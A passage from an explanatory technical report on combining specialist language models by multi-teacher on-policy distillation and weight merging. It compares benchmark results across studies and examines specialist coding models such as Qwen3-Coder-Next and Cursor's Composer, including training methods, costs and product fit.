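A shared student also has to divide its learning among the teachers. As in mixed RL, long answers can outweigh short ones. Ma and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each answer first, while *M3OPD-Reasoner* averages over the whole batch. *Open-MOPD* (2026) looks at imbalance between skills. It allows about 16,000 tokens for mathematics and coding answers but only 2,000 for instruction-following, and its method aims for a one-third share for each of the three domains.

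### Large models trained this way

The table lists four large models whose developers combined specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | More than ten |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Nine: three domains at three effort levels |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 309 billion | Specialists in five domains |
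| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | Twelve |

DeepSeek kept most of the post-training process it had used for DeepSeek-V3.2, but replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with distillation. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum over the teachers:

loss = w₁ × KL(student ‖ teacher₁) + … + w_N × KL(student ‖ teacher_N)

The weights w reflect how important DeepSeek considers each specialist. DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the losses common in weight merging and mixed RL, but its description of the method includes no scores for those alternatives.

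The student also learned different reasoning lengths from different teachers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can answer without reasoning, reason at length, or reason for as long as it can. A special format marks whether an answer includes reasoning, and the longest mode adds an instruction at the start of the prompt. These cues let one set of weights reproduce behaviors that would otherwise conflict.

Moonshot organised Kimi K3's specialists around the same two distinctions, domain and effort. The abstract of its technical report describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. The model card lists low, high and max as the levels users can choose. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent commentary, gives the number of teachers as nine, one for each combination of domain and effort, and third-party study notes give the same figure.

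Each training prompt for Kimi K3 therefore needs two labels, one for its subject and one for its effort level. A programming question at low effort goes to a teacher trained to solve such problems briefly, while the same question at maximum effort goes to one trained to work on them for much longer. According to a published summary of the Kimi K3 report, Moonshot uses a clipped signal based on the teacher's probabilities, much like Ma and colleagues' single-token version. If so, two of the largest open-weight models handle noise in opposite ways, since DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

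Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash in the three stages that Ma and colleagues describe: general SFT, separate RL for each specialist, and distillation. The specialist teachers covered mathematics, programming, instruction-following, software engineering and tool use. The finished model did about as well as its teachers on most tests.

A developer can also repeat the process. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from their combined 30-billion-parameter model, then distilled them back into it, and both skills improved further. The model's software skill hardly changed, even though they trained no new software specialist and included no software prompts in the second distillation. This suggests that a company could update one or two skills without retraining the others, though Ma and colleagues tried only one such round.

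### The cost of keeping many teachers

Distilling many teachers into one student requires storing every teacher's weights. DeepSeek stores most of each teacher's weights in a compressed form that takes half a byte per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes about 0.8 terabytes, and ten take about 8 terabytes. That is several times the graphics processor memory in a typical server, and the student needs memory too, including extra for training.

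Ma and colleagues run each teacher as a separate service outside the training program. The program sends each answer to the matching teacher as soon as the student finishes it, while the student is still writing others. The teachers' work adds almost nothing to the total time, because writing the answers takes much longer than reading them. But every teacher occupies its own hardware throughout the run, even when few prompts belong to its domain.

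DeepSeek instead keeps all the teachers' weights in central storage and loads each teacher when needed, spreading its weights over many processors. This allows almost any number of teachers but requires moving large amounts of data. The transfers run in the background so that training doesn't have to wait for them.

Comparing the whole vocabulary creates a second storage problem. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per number, the teacher's output for one 100,000-token answer would take up 20 gigabytes. The top-k version with k = 64 needs only 64 probabilities at each position, which is little enough data to send over a network like an ordinary reward. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary but reduces the storage needed by saving the output of the teacher's last internal layer, a much shorter list of numbers. When the student trains on that answer, the program passes the list through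 the teacher's final step to recover the full set of probabilities.

Each teacher has its own large table of weights for that final step. DeepSeek therefore sorts the answers in each small batch by teacher, so that the program loads each table once and never holds more than one in a processor's memory.

Comparisons that cover only the distillation stage leave out the compute used to train the specialists. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student reached its instruction-following teacher's level after about 25,000 answers in that domain, but training the teacher with RL had taken about 175,000.

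## How much is lost when specialists are combined?

In an experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, multi-teacher on-policy distillation kept about 94% of what three specialists had gained over their shared starting model. In experiments with smaller models, the same method kept less than half. The loss depends on how training balances the domains, how the developer made the specialists, and whether the tests cover skills that the combined model was trained on.

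### Six methods on one model

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of building one model for mathematics, instruction-following and software repair, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after general SFT. All except mixed RL and sequential RL use the team's RL specialists for the three domains.

RL had improved some skills much more than others. It raised the software score by 15.4 points but the mathematics score by only 9.3, so a plain average of the scores would give more weight to software. Ma and colleagues therefore put each domain on a common scale:

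normalised score = (combined model − starting model) / (specialist − starting model)

A normalised score of 0 means no improvement over the starting model, and 1 means the combined model is as good as the specialist. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model scored 35.8%, the specialist 51.2% and the model trained by on-policy distillation 50.4%. The distilled model's normalised score is therefore (50.4 − 35.8) / (51.2 − 35.8), or about 0.95. The overall score is the average of the scores for the three domains.

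| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Offline distillation | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential RL | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Plain averaging kept about a third of the gains, as one would expect if each skill depended on changes in only one of the three specialists. Offline distillation did worst on software repair, the longest kind of task, as one would expect from exposure bias. Sequential RL trained instruction-following first, then mathematics, then software, and the mathematics score fell during the software stage. Ma and colleagues tried only this order, and another might have worked better.

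They also developed the winning method, and mixed RL came close to it. More than half of the lead over mixed RL comes from software repair, where the scores were 50.4% and 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500 with one attempt at each. Chance could easily produce a 4-point difference on a test of this size, which would change the overall score by almost 0.09, more than the whole lead of 0.055. Mixed RL ranks second and task arithmetic third on the overall score, but averaging the raw scores of the three domains puts task arithmetic slightly ahead (64.2 to 63.9).

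Ma and colleagues also report results for the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash.

| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
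| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

The combined model scored below its specialist on two tests, by 2.2 points on IFBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Both the drops and the gains are small enough to be noise. The results show that on-policy distillation can work in a large model, but not whether it works better than other methods, because no others were tested at this size.

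### Why a student with the right teachers can fall short

*Open-MOPD* (August 2026) found much larger losses in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The shared starting model averaged 25.67 on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The three specialists, each tested only in its own domain, averaged 32.35. A single student that learned from all three averaged 28.05, which is 36% of the specialists' gain over the starting model.

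Every training prompt had a correct domain label, so the right teacher always marked the answer. The researchers also trained three separate students with one teacher each, and these students averaged 31.55. Distillation alone therefore lowered the average by only 0.8 points, and putting all three skills into one student lowered it by another 3.5.

Disagreement among the teachers was not the main problem. When all three teachers scored the same tokens, the highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest for only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving the tokens with the most disagreement out of training made the student slightly worse.

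The main problem was that the answers differed greatly in length. Mathematics and programming answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following answers averaged 409. The training program averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so instruction-following supplied only 0.99% of the tokens that determined the update, despite making up 20.3% of the prompts. Instruction-following also lost the most, ending 6.2 points below the student trained on it alone, compared with 1.9 points for mathematics. Ma and colleagues averaged the loss within each answer, which avoids this imbalance and may be one reason their student lost so little.

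*Open-MOPD* makes three changes to the training:

- It weights each domain's tokens so that the domains contribute equally. An instruction-following token then counts about 33 times as much as before. This added 1.17 points, nearly all in instruction-following.
- It gives more weight to domains where the student's probabilities are still far from the teacher's, which added 0.72 points. With the opposite rule, training broke down at step 74.
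- When the program uses one batch of answers for several updates, it recalculates the student's probabilities before each update. This added 0.81 points.

The full method reached 31.24, keeping 83% of the specialists' gain. However, 1.23 points of the improvement came from switching to four updates per batch. With that setup, the plain method kept 54% of the gain, and the three changes raised this to 83%.

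*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite imbalance in Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Instruction-following again supplied only about 1% of the tokens, but the teacher's feedback on them was much stronger, and mathematics barely improved. At the start of the 4-billion-parameter student's training, instruction-following accounted for 94% of the combined gradient when every answer was weighted equally, and 88% when every token was.

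Their remedy measures how widely the feedback varies, using its standard deviation σ, and multiplies each domain's feedback by

multiplier = σ for all domains together / σ for this domain

with limits of 0.25 and 4. Instruction-following usually received the lowest multiplier, 0.25, and mathematics between 1.5 and 2.1. This raised the average score by 1.2 to 2.4 points, mostly through mathematics. In the two smaller models, turning down instruction-following alone produced most of the gain.

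*Open-MOPD* thus gives instruction-following more weight, while Li and colleagues give it less. Both can be right for their own models, because the strength of the feedback depends on how far each specialist has moved from the student. A developer needs to measure the number of tokens and the strength of the feedback before choosing weights.

The next table shows how much of the specialists' gain each method kept, calculated from the average scores in the two studies. A dash means there is no comparable result.

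| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain on-policy distillation | 36% | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| Rebalanced on-policy distillation | 83% | 61% | 76% | 53% |
| Mixed RL | 49% | – | – | – |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 107% | 86% | 74% |
| Offline distillation | – | 109% | 128% | 120% |
| Plain averaging | 33% | 51% | 55% | 37% |

Plain on-policy distillation, which did best in Ma and colleagues' comparison, did worse than task arithmetic in all four of these models. Offline distillation did best in the three Qwen models, but the training was not equal. Offline distillation used a learning rate up to ten times as high, and its example answers could be twice as long as the ones the on-policy students wrote. Doubling the number of updates improved the rebalanced students by 0.5 to 1.2 points, but they still did worse than offline distillation.

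A third group, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*), reused the models that the *Open-MOPD* researchers had released. Plain on-policy distillation averaged 31.36, the *Open-MOPD* method 31.39 and task arithmetic 31.48, so the advantage of rebalancing over plain distillation almost disappeared. This suggests that the improvement depends on the setup, and differences in training and testing may explain the result.

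Their own method merges the specialists with task arithmetic, then applies on-policy distillation to the merged model. It weights each domain by how far the student's task scores trail the teacher's, because a student can word its answers differently from its teacher and still solve as many problems. The method scored 32.22, improving in mathematics and instruction-following but losing 1.1 points in programming. Its lead over the other methods is under one point, and the result comes from one small model.

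These results don't show how the methods rank. Task arithmetic kept at least 72% of the gain in each of these models and needed almost no computing. A developer can therefore try it first and judge any method that needs more computing by how much it improves on task arithmetic.

### Which specialists make good teachers?

Training can go badly wrong when teacher and student don't share an origin. When Ma and colleagues used an outside mathematics teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's mathematics average fell from 50.0% to 48.6%, and its overall normalised score was 0.600 instead of 0.937. With the top-k version, the student solved fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems, and its overall score was −1.19. Software repair, which still had its original teacher, did not get worse in either run.

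The student and teacher don't always need a shared starting point. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B, and the student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the kinds of mathematics it had practised. Both were finished models from one family, so they may have written in similar ways. Ma and colleagues' student, by contrast, had learned from different SFT examples than its outside teacher had.

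A shared starting point is not always enough, either. In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists from Qwen3.5-9B by SFT or RL and compared them as teachers. They prepared three teachers with nearly equal scores at operating a mobile phone. The starting model scored 17.7%. The distance in the table is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's score | Distance from start | Student's score | Share of teacher's gain |
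|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.8 | 2.27 | 19.9 | 44% |
| SFT, then RL | 23.4 | 1.77 | 21.4 | 65% |
| RL | 23.4 | 0.53 | 24.2 | 115% |

Students learned more from teachers that had stayed closer to the starting model. The phone test has only 117 tasks with three attempts at each, so chance could explain the 4.3-point difference between the best and worst students. But RL teachers also produced better students than SFT teachers did in geometry and in finding items on a screen, even though the RL teachers' own scores were lower on both.

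When one student learned all three skills, it again did better with RL teachers, averaging 60.0% against 59.0% with SFT teachers. The gap looks larger when each student's gain is measured as a share of its teachers' gain (138% against 85%), partly because the RL teachers had gained less. In geometry, the student of the SFT teachers did better.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily from a teacher that is already similar to it. In support of this, the students' most likely tokens came to agree with those of the RL teachers more quickly than with those of the SFT teachers, or agreed more from the start. But the researchers did not vary similarity separately from the training method, so something else about RL could be responsible. The explanation fits the earlier evidence that RL usually changes a model less than SFT does.

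DeepSeek's order, SFT and then RL, may still be right for skills the starting model lacks, because RL alone needs some early successes to learn from.

### Combining specialists without training

A developer may be able to get a similar result without a distillation run. Yang, Fan and colleagues (*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) combined the mathematics and programming specialists that the Olmo team had trained by RL from Olmo 3 7B. Each specialist answered 256 practice problems, and a program discarded wrong and unfinished answers. They then ran each specialist once on its remaining answers and recorded the inputs to every layer.

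For each layer, the method looks for weights that reproduce both specialists' outputs as closely as possible, each on the text that specialist wrote. This problem has an exact solution:

W = W₀ + (Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂)(G₁ + G₂)⁻¹

W₀ is the layer's starting weights, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from training each specialist. G₁ and G₂ describe the layer's inputs from each kind of text. With one weight and one input, G is the average squared input. Suppose mathematics training raised the weight by 0.6, programming training did not change it, and G is 9 for mathematics text and 1 for code. The combined change is (0.6 × 9 + 0 × 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.54, whereas plain averaging would give 0.3. The method keeps most of the change because the weight matters much more for mathematics text than for code.

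| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 63.4 | 45.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 43.3 | 91.8 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Programming specialist | 30.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 53.6 |
| Combined model | 38.3 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 61.1 |

The combined model has the best average, but it is slightly worse than the relevant specialist on five of the seven tests. Picking the right specialist for each test would give an average of 62.8, and the combined model kept about 94% of that gain over the starting model. This is less impressive than it looks, because the starting model had received no SFT and almost any RL helped it. The programming specialist alone achieved about 70% of the gain.

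The choice of practice answers affected results on the hardest problems. Some of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These were few, but long enough to make up a large share of the tokens. The combined model did no better on AIME 2025 than a model made by task arithmetic when these answers were included, but once they were removed, it matched the specialist when both ran in the same number format.

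The procedure took a few GPU-hours per specialist. However, the experiment included no model trained by ordinary on-policy distillation, so it can't show that such training is unnecessary. Task arithmetic did about as well as this method on MATH-500 and the programming tests, and the method's advantage on AIME 2025 was measured on 30 problems. Like other weight-merging methods, it needs specialists that share an architecture and were trained from the same starting model.

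### What happens outside the practised tasks?

A combined model can match its specialists on the tasks it was trained on but lose other skills. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled them into new copies of the same model, called students. With one teacher, the students reached 97% of the specialists' scores on two easier tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. On three harder competition tests, they scored an average of 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B.

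The specialists had lost even more on the harder tests, 11.4 points, so the students may have copied part of the loss. But students of Qwen3-32B also lost 3.0 points, even though that teacher was generally better than the starting model. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points, while models trained with mixed RL lost 15.7.

The way Wang and colleagues grouped the tests exaggerates the effect. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one of the three specialists scored at most 97% of the starting model's result, so every test in that group was one on which some specialist had already got worse. A separate experiment avoids this problem by defining difficulty as the number of arithmetic operations. The teacher, a very small model, practised problems with 11 to 14 operations. Its student kept 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on those problems, but only 76%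 to 86% on problems with 15 to 17.

When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with problems from a more varied collection and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat its starting model on all five tests. Another remedy used the starting model as an extra teacher on programming prompts. This raised one competition score by 6.7 points, about two problems, and lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.2 points.

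Learning two skills separately also doesn't guarantee that a model can use them together. One student learned programming from one teacher and reading long documents from another, and improved at both. But on questions about long programs, it scored 44%, the same as the starting model, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%. This test has only 50 questions, so the student was three questions behind the weaker teacher. Students also trailed the better teacher on software repair and on mathematics in long documents, which makes the pattern more convincing. Mixed RL had a similar problem, with an average shortfall of 26%, compared with 24% for distillation.

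Companies train on much broader data than these experiments used, so their losses may be smaller. Still, a developer who tests only the domains that had teachers could miss losses in other domains.

### Can a combined model beat its specialists?

A combined model often scores better on average across domains than any one specialist, because each specialist is weak outside its own domain. It is harder for the combined model to beat each specialist in that specialist's own domain. Distillation trains the combined model, called the student, only to match the specialists, called its teachers. The student can still outperform a teacher if practice in another domain helps, or if it learns the teacher's method without all of the teacher's mistakes.

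In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the student of the three RL teachers beat them all. It averaged 69.7% on six tests of finding items on a screen, against 67.7% for the teacher of that skill. A student trained on that skill alone reached 71.2%, so practice in other domains doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison favours the student, because Huang and colleagues reported its best version as judged by the test scores, and chose teacher versions that matched one another instead of the strongest ones.

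Li and colleagues' offline distillation gives better evidence, because they fixed the length of training in advance. At all three model sizes, the student beat the programming specialist by 2 to 5 points, matched or slightly beat the mathematics specialist, and did slightly worse than the instruction-following specialist. The comparison covers one set of specialists at each size, so it shows that a combined model can beat a specialist in one domain, but not that it usually will.

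More RL is a more direct way to improve on the first specialists. In Ma and colleagues' second round of training, the new specialists reached an overall normalised score of 1.030, slightly above the original ones. The new combined model scored 0.986, up from 0.937 but still just short of the original specialists.

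## What does a dedicated specialist gain and give up?

Two well-documented specialist models released as products in 2026 are for programming. Qwen3-Coder-Next, from the Qwen team, kept nearly all the general knowledge of its general-purpose counterpart. Composer, from the code-editor company Cursor, came close to some of the strongest general models at coding, for as little as a tenth of the cost per task. Neither developer published tests of creative writing or everyday conversation, so outsiders can't tell how much of those skills the models lost.

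### A coding model and its general sibling

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token. The team started from the base version of Qwen3-Next, a general model of the same size, and trained it on trillions more tokens, mainly code and web pages about subjects such as programming and mathematics. After SFT, the team trained separate specialists for web development, work inside coding tools, single questions and software engineering, then distilled them into one model. The table compares the final model with the general Qwen3-Next.

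| Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 83.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competition programming) | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 52.9 | 66.2 |
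| EvalPlus (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| FullStackBench, English (practical programming) | 62.3 | 60.6 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 66.6 | 63.6 |

The MMLU-Pro difference is within noise. The drop on SuperGPQA is only about one point, but it is probably real because that test has more than 26,000 questions. The gain on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30, which would be weak evidence alone, but the coding model also scored 6 to 16 points higher on the other three mathematics competitions.

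The specialist's coding results are more mixed than one would expect. It beat its general sibling on six of the 11 coding tests and did worse on the other five. The largest loss, on BIRD-SQL, is probably more than noise if the Qwen team used the public set of about 1,500 questions. Much of the extra training covered whole software projects and agent work, so the model may have had less practice at database queries, though the team doesn't test this explanation.

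The two models did not receive equal training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of specialising. The Qwen team attributes the gain in mathematics to reasoning skills learned from code. Research on transfer makes that plausible, but the extra training text also included mathematics. A fairer test would give Qwen3-Next the same amount of further training on general material.

The Qwen team also leaves the general model from the same family out of the tests that matter most for this specialist, which measure how well agents repair software. It compares Qwen3-Coder-Next with much larger models instead. On SWE-bench Verified, with all three models running in the same agent program, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 70.6%, DeepSeek-V3.2 70.2% and Kimi K2.5 73.2%. The two larger models use more than ten times as many parameters for each token. They led by 3 to 5 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

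A coding specialist without vision is worse at some kinds of programming. Qwen3-Coder-Next can't look at a web page it has built. To choose training examples for web development, its developers had a separate vision-language model look at screenshots of the finished pages. They list interface design as a weakness and plan to add vision to later models.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent, and customers can choose among models from several companies. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, its own model for that agent. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first compared three open-weight models to find a starting point. It tested how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code.

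Kimi K2.5 scored highest on programming knowledge, at 83.2%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because its results were strong overall and it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor left out tests of agent work because RL can change those abilities so much that scores from before RL predict later performance poorly.

Cursor then continued pretraining on a mixture that was mostly code. To test whether this stage helped later training, the researchers trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of it, then gave each the same RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL.

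The last stage was RL on programming tasks inside copies of real Cursor sessions. The model edited files, ran commands and searched the code with the same kinds of tools as in the product, and Cursor ran a duplicate of its server software to support them. Cursor rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised bad habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. During training, the model also began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added new rewards in response to behaviour like this.

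Cursor also penalised unnecessary work. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and the developer chooses k and q. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, 3 units of work cost a penalty of 2, 8 units cost 4, and 15 units cost 6. The first 3 units therefore cost as much as the next 5 or the 7 after that. Wasted effort is expensive on a quick edit, when a programmer is waiting, but the model can still keep working on a hard problem.

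The table shows results from Cursor's own agent software, except for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where the score comes from Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

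Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench but only 8.6 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench Multilingual gain nearly disappears if the baseline is instead the 73.0% that Moonshot, using its own setup, reports for Kimi K2.5.

Cursor builds CursorBench from its engineers' real sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines on two common SWE-bench tests. The task descriptions are also much shorter, so the model has to work out what the engineer meant. The large gain may therefore reflect skills that public tests miss, but it may also reflect how closely the training matched Cursor's tools and its engineers' habits. In that case, the model would be less impressive elsewhere.

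The technical report contains no results outside programming. Cursor tested how the model handles vague requests, interruptions and questions that call for an answer instead of an edit, but only in coding sessions. Cursor gives no figures for how much of Kimi K2.5's general knowledge or image understanding the model kept. Outsiders can't easily measure this because Cursor offers no separate programming interface (API) for its Composer models. Artificial Analysis notes this restriction for the next version, Composer 2.5.

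### From Composer 2.5 to Grok

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests provide a verifiable reward.

Composer 2.5 also learned from short hints. For example, if it tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a list of the available tools at that point and recalculated the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to give closer to those probabilities without the hint, a form of self-distillation. This corrects a single bad step, which would hardly affect the final reward in a session with hundreds of tool calls.

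The new version scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, between the scores Cursor lists for Claude Opus 4.7 (80.5%) and GPT-5.5 (77.8%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but far below GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Cursor says its own training accounts for 85% of the model's total compute, which would be nearly six times as much as Moonshot used to train the model Cursor started from.

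In July, Cursor released Grok 4.5 together with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, which bought Cursor in 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls Composer 2.5 a "coding specialist" and Grok 4.5 the company's first model for more than software engineering. The training mixture for Grok 4.5 was deliberately broader and included scientific problems, research papers and other professional work.

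Cursor does publish non-coding results for the Grok models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model, released in September, scored 19.6% on a test of legal work, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 6.7%. On a test of clinical reasoning, Grok 4.7 scored 56.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 62.1%. Grok 4.7 has a different, larger base model than Composer, so these results don't show how well Composer would do at law or medicine.

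Cursor kept offering Composer 2.5 alongside the Grok models, but by November 2026 it had not released Composer 3. In *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a thread on the company's forum, several customers say they prefer Composer for everyday coding because it is fast and cheap, and some find it more reliable than Grok 4.6. People who post in such a thread are not typical customers. A staff member replied that Cursor still planned new models of that size, but a smaller model need not be a coding specialist. On 30 November, the Cursor product itself became Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

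### Where do the savings come from?

Companies usually charge for models by the token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes:

cost of a task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

An agent reads far more than it writes because it goes through files and test results at every step. The table shows what a hypothetical task with 500,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens would cost at list prices. The prices for Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 come from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

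| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.29 |
| Composer 2.5, fast version | $3 | $15 | $1.73 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $6 | $1.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $2.30 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $5.75 |

The standard version of Composer 2.5 is by far the cheapest, but Cursor defaults to the fast version, which costs more in this example than the broader Grok 4.7. A specialist is therefore not always cheaper than a generalist, even one from the same company.

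The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports measurements by Artificial Analysis. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in Cursor's command-line tool, while Opus 4.7 at its highest effort cost $4.14 in Claude Code. Composer took 6.7 minutes per task, while the newer Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes at medium effort and 17.7 at its highest. Comparisons with Opus at its highest effort make Composer look especially good, since customers can choose a lower setting to save time or money.

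Specialising a model does not in itself reduce the compute needed to run it. Composer 2 uses as many parameters for each token as Kimi K2.5, and Qwen3-Coder-Next uses as many as Qwen3-Next. Further training raised Composer 2's CursorBench score from 36.0% to 61.3%, while its compute per token stayed about the same. Specialising saves compute when it makes a smaller model good enough to replace a larger one.

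Owning a coding model also makes a company less dependent on its competitors, because it can keep its main product running if one of them stops supplying models. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026, but later extended the access without announcing a new end date, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports. Cursor still depended partly on another company, because Composer was built on that company's open-weight model.

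### How closely should a model fit one product?

A specialist can learn the exact tools, formats and conventions of the product it will run in. Cursor trained Composer in its own agent software, so the wrong tool calls the model made in training were mistakes it might also make with customers. A general model has to work in many companies' software.

The Qwen team trained models on records of work done with one agent program, tested them with another, and found that much of the skill did not carry over. Models trained on records from OpenHands, a program designed for software engineering, did poorly in SWE-agent, while those trained on SWE-agent records did moderately well in OpenHands. A coding specialist can therefore lose some of its advantage if its developer redesigns the product it runs in.

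To avoid this, the Qwen team trained its coding model on 21 formats for describing and calling tools. With the same amount of data, more formats led to higher scores on SWE-bench Verified. The team then tested whether models could produce valid tool calls in five coding environments.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
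| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |

On the Qwen team's own test, GLM-4.7 got a perfect score in one environment and failed completely in another, which suggests that it had learned particular formats. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, did slightly better on average than Qwen's specialist, even though the test may have favoured Qwen's model. Varied training seems to matter more here than whether the model specialises in code.

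A specialist's developer also has more freedom in choosing rewards. Cursor could reward short, quick work on small edits without checking whether the same rewards would make long essays worse. Even so, the Qwen team used mostly natural text in the extra pretraining, because large amounts of artificial data improved the targeted tasks but risked making the model's answers less varied and the model harder to adapt later.

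### The burden of extra models

Every additional model needs its own tests, safety checks and updates. A company with four models that must each work in five coding tools has 20 combinations to test, and another specialist adds five more. Cursor also has to keep updating its private tests, because developers now give agents longer and more varied jobs than they did when it wrote the first ones.

Customers share this burden when a company retires a model. On 7 April 2026, OpenAI removed six models from the menu in Codex, its coding agent, and a week later withdrew them for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. Four of the six were coding versions (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Model Lifecycle*). In June, *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) warned that settings naming GPT-5.2-Codex would stop working on 23 July. SpaceXAI ended API support for grok-build-0.1 in November, which required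 immediate migration, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). Companies retire general models too, including two of the six in April, but keeping separate lines gives them more models to retire.

A product with several specialists also has to decide which one should handle each request. Suppose a company has a coding specialist that completes 80% of coding requests and a writing specialist that completes 50% of them. One general model would complete 74%. If a routing program sends a share r of the coding requests to the right specialist, the success rate is

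0.80 × r + 0.50 × (1 − r)

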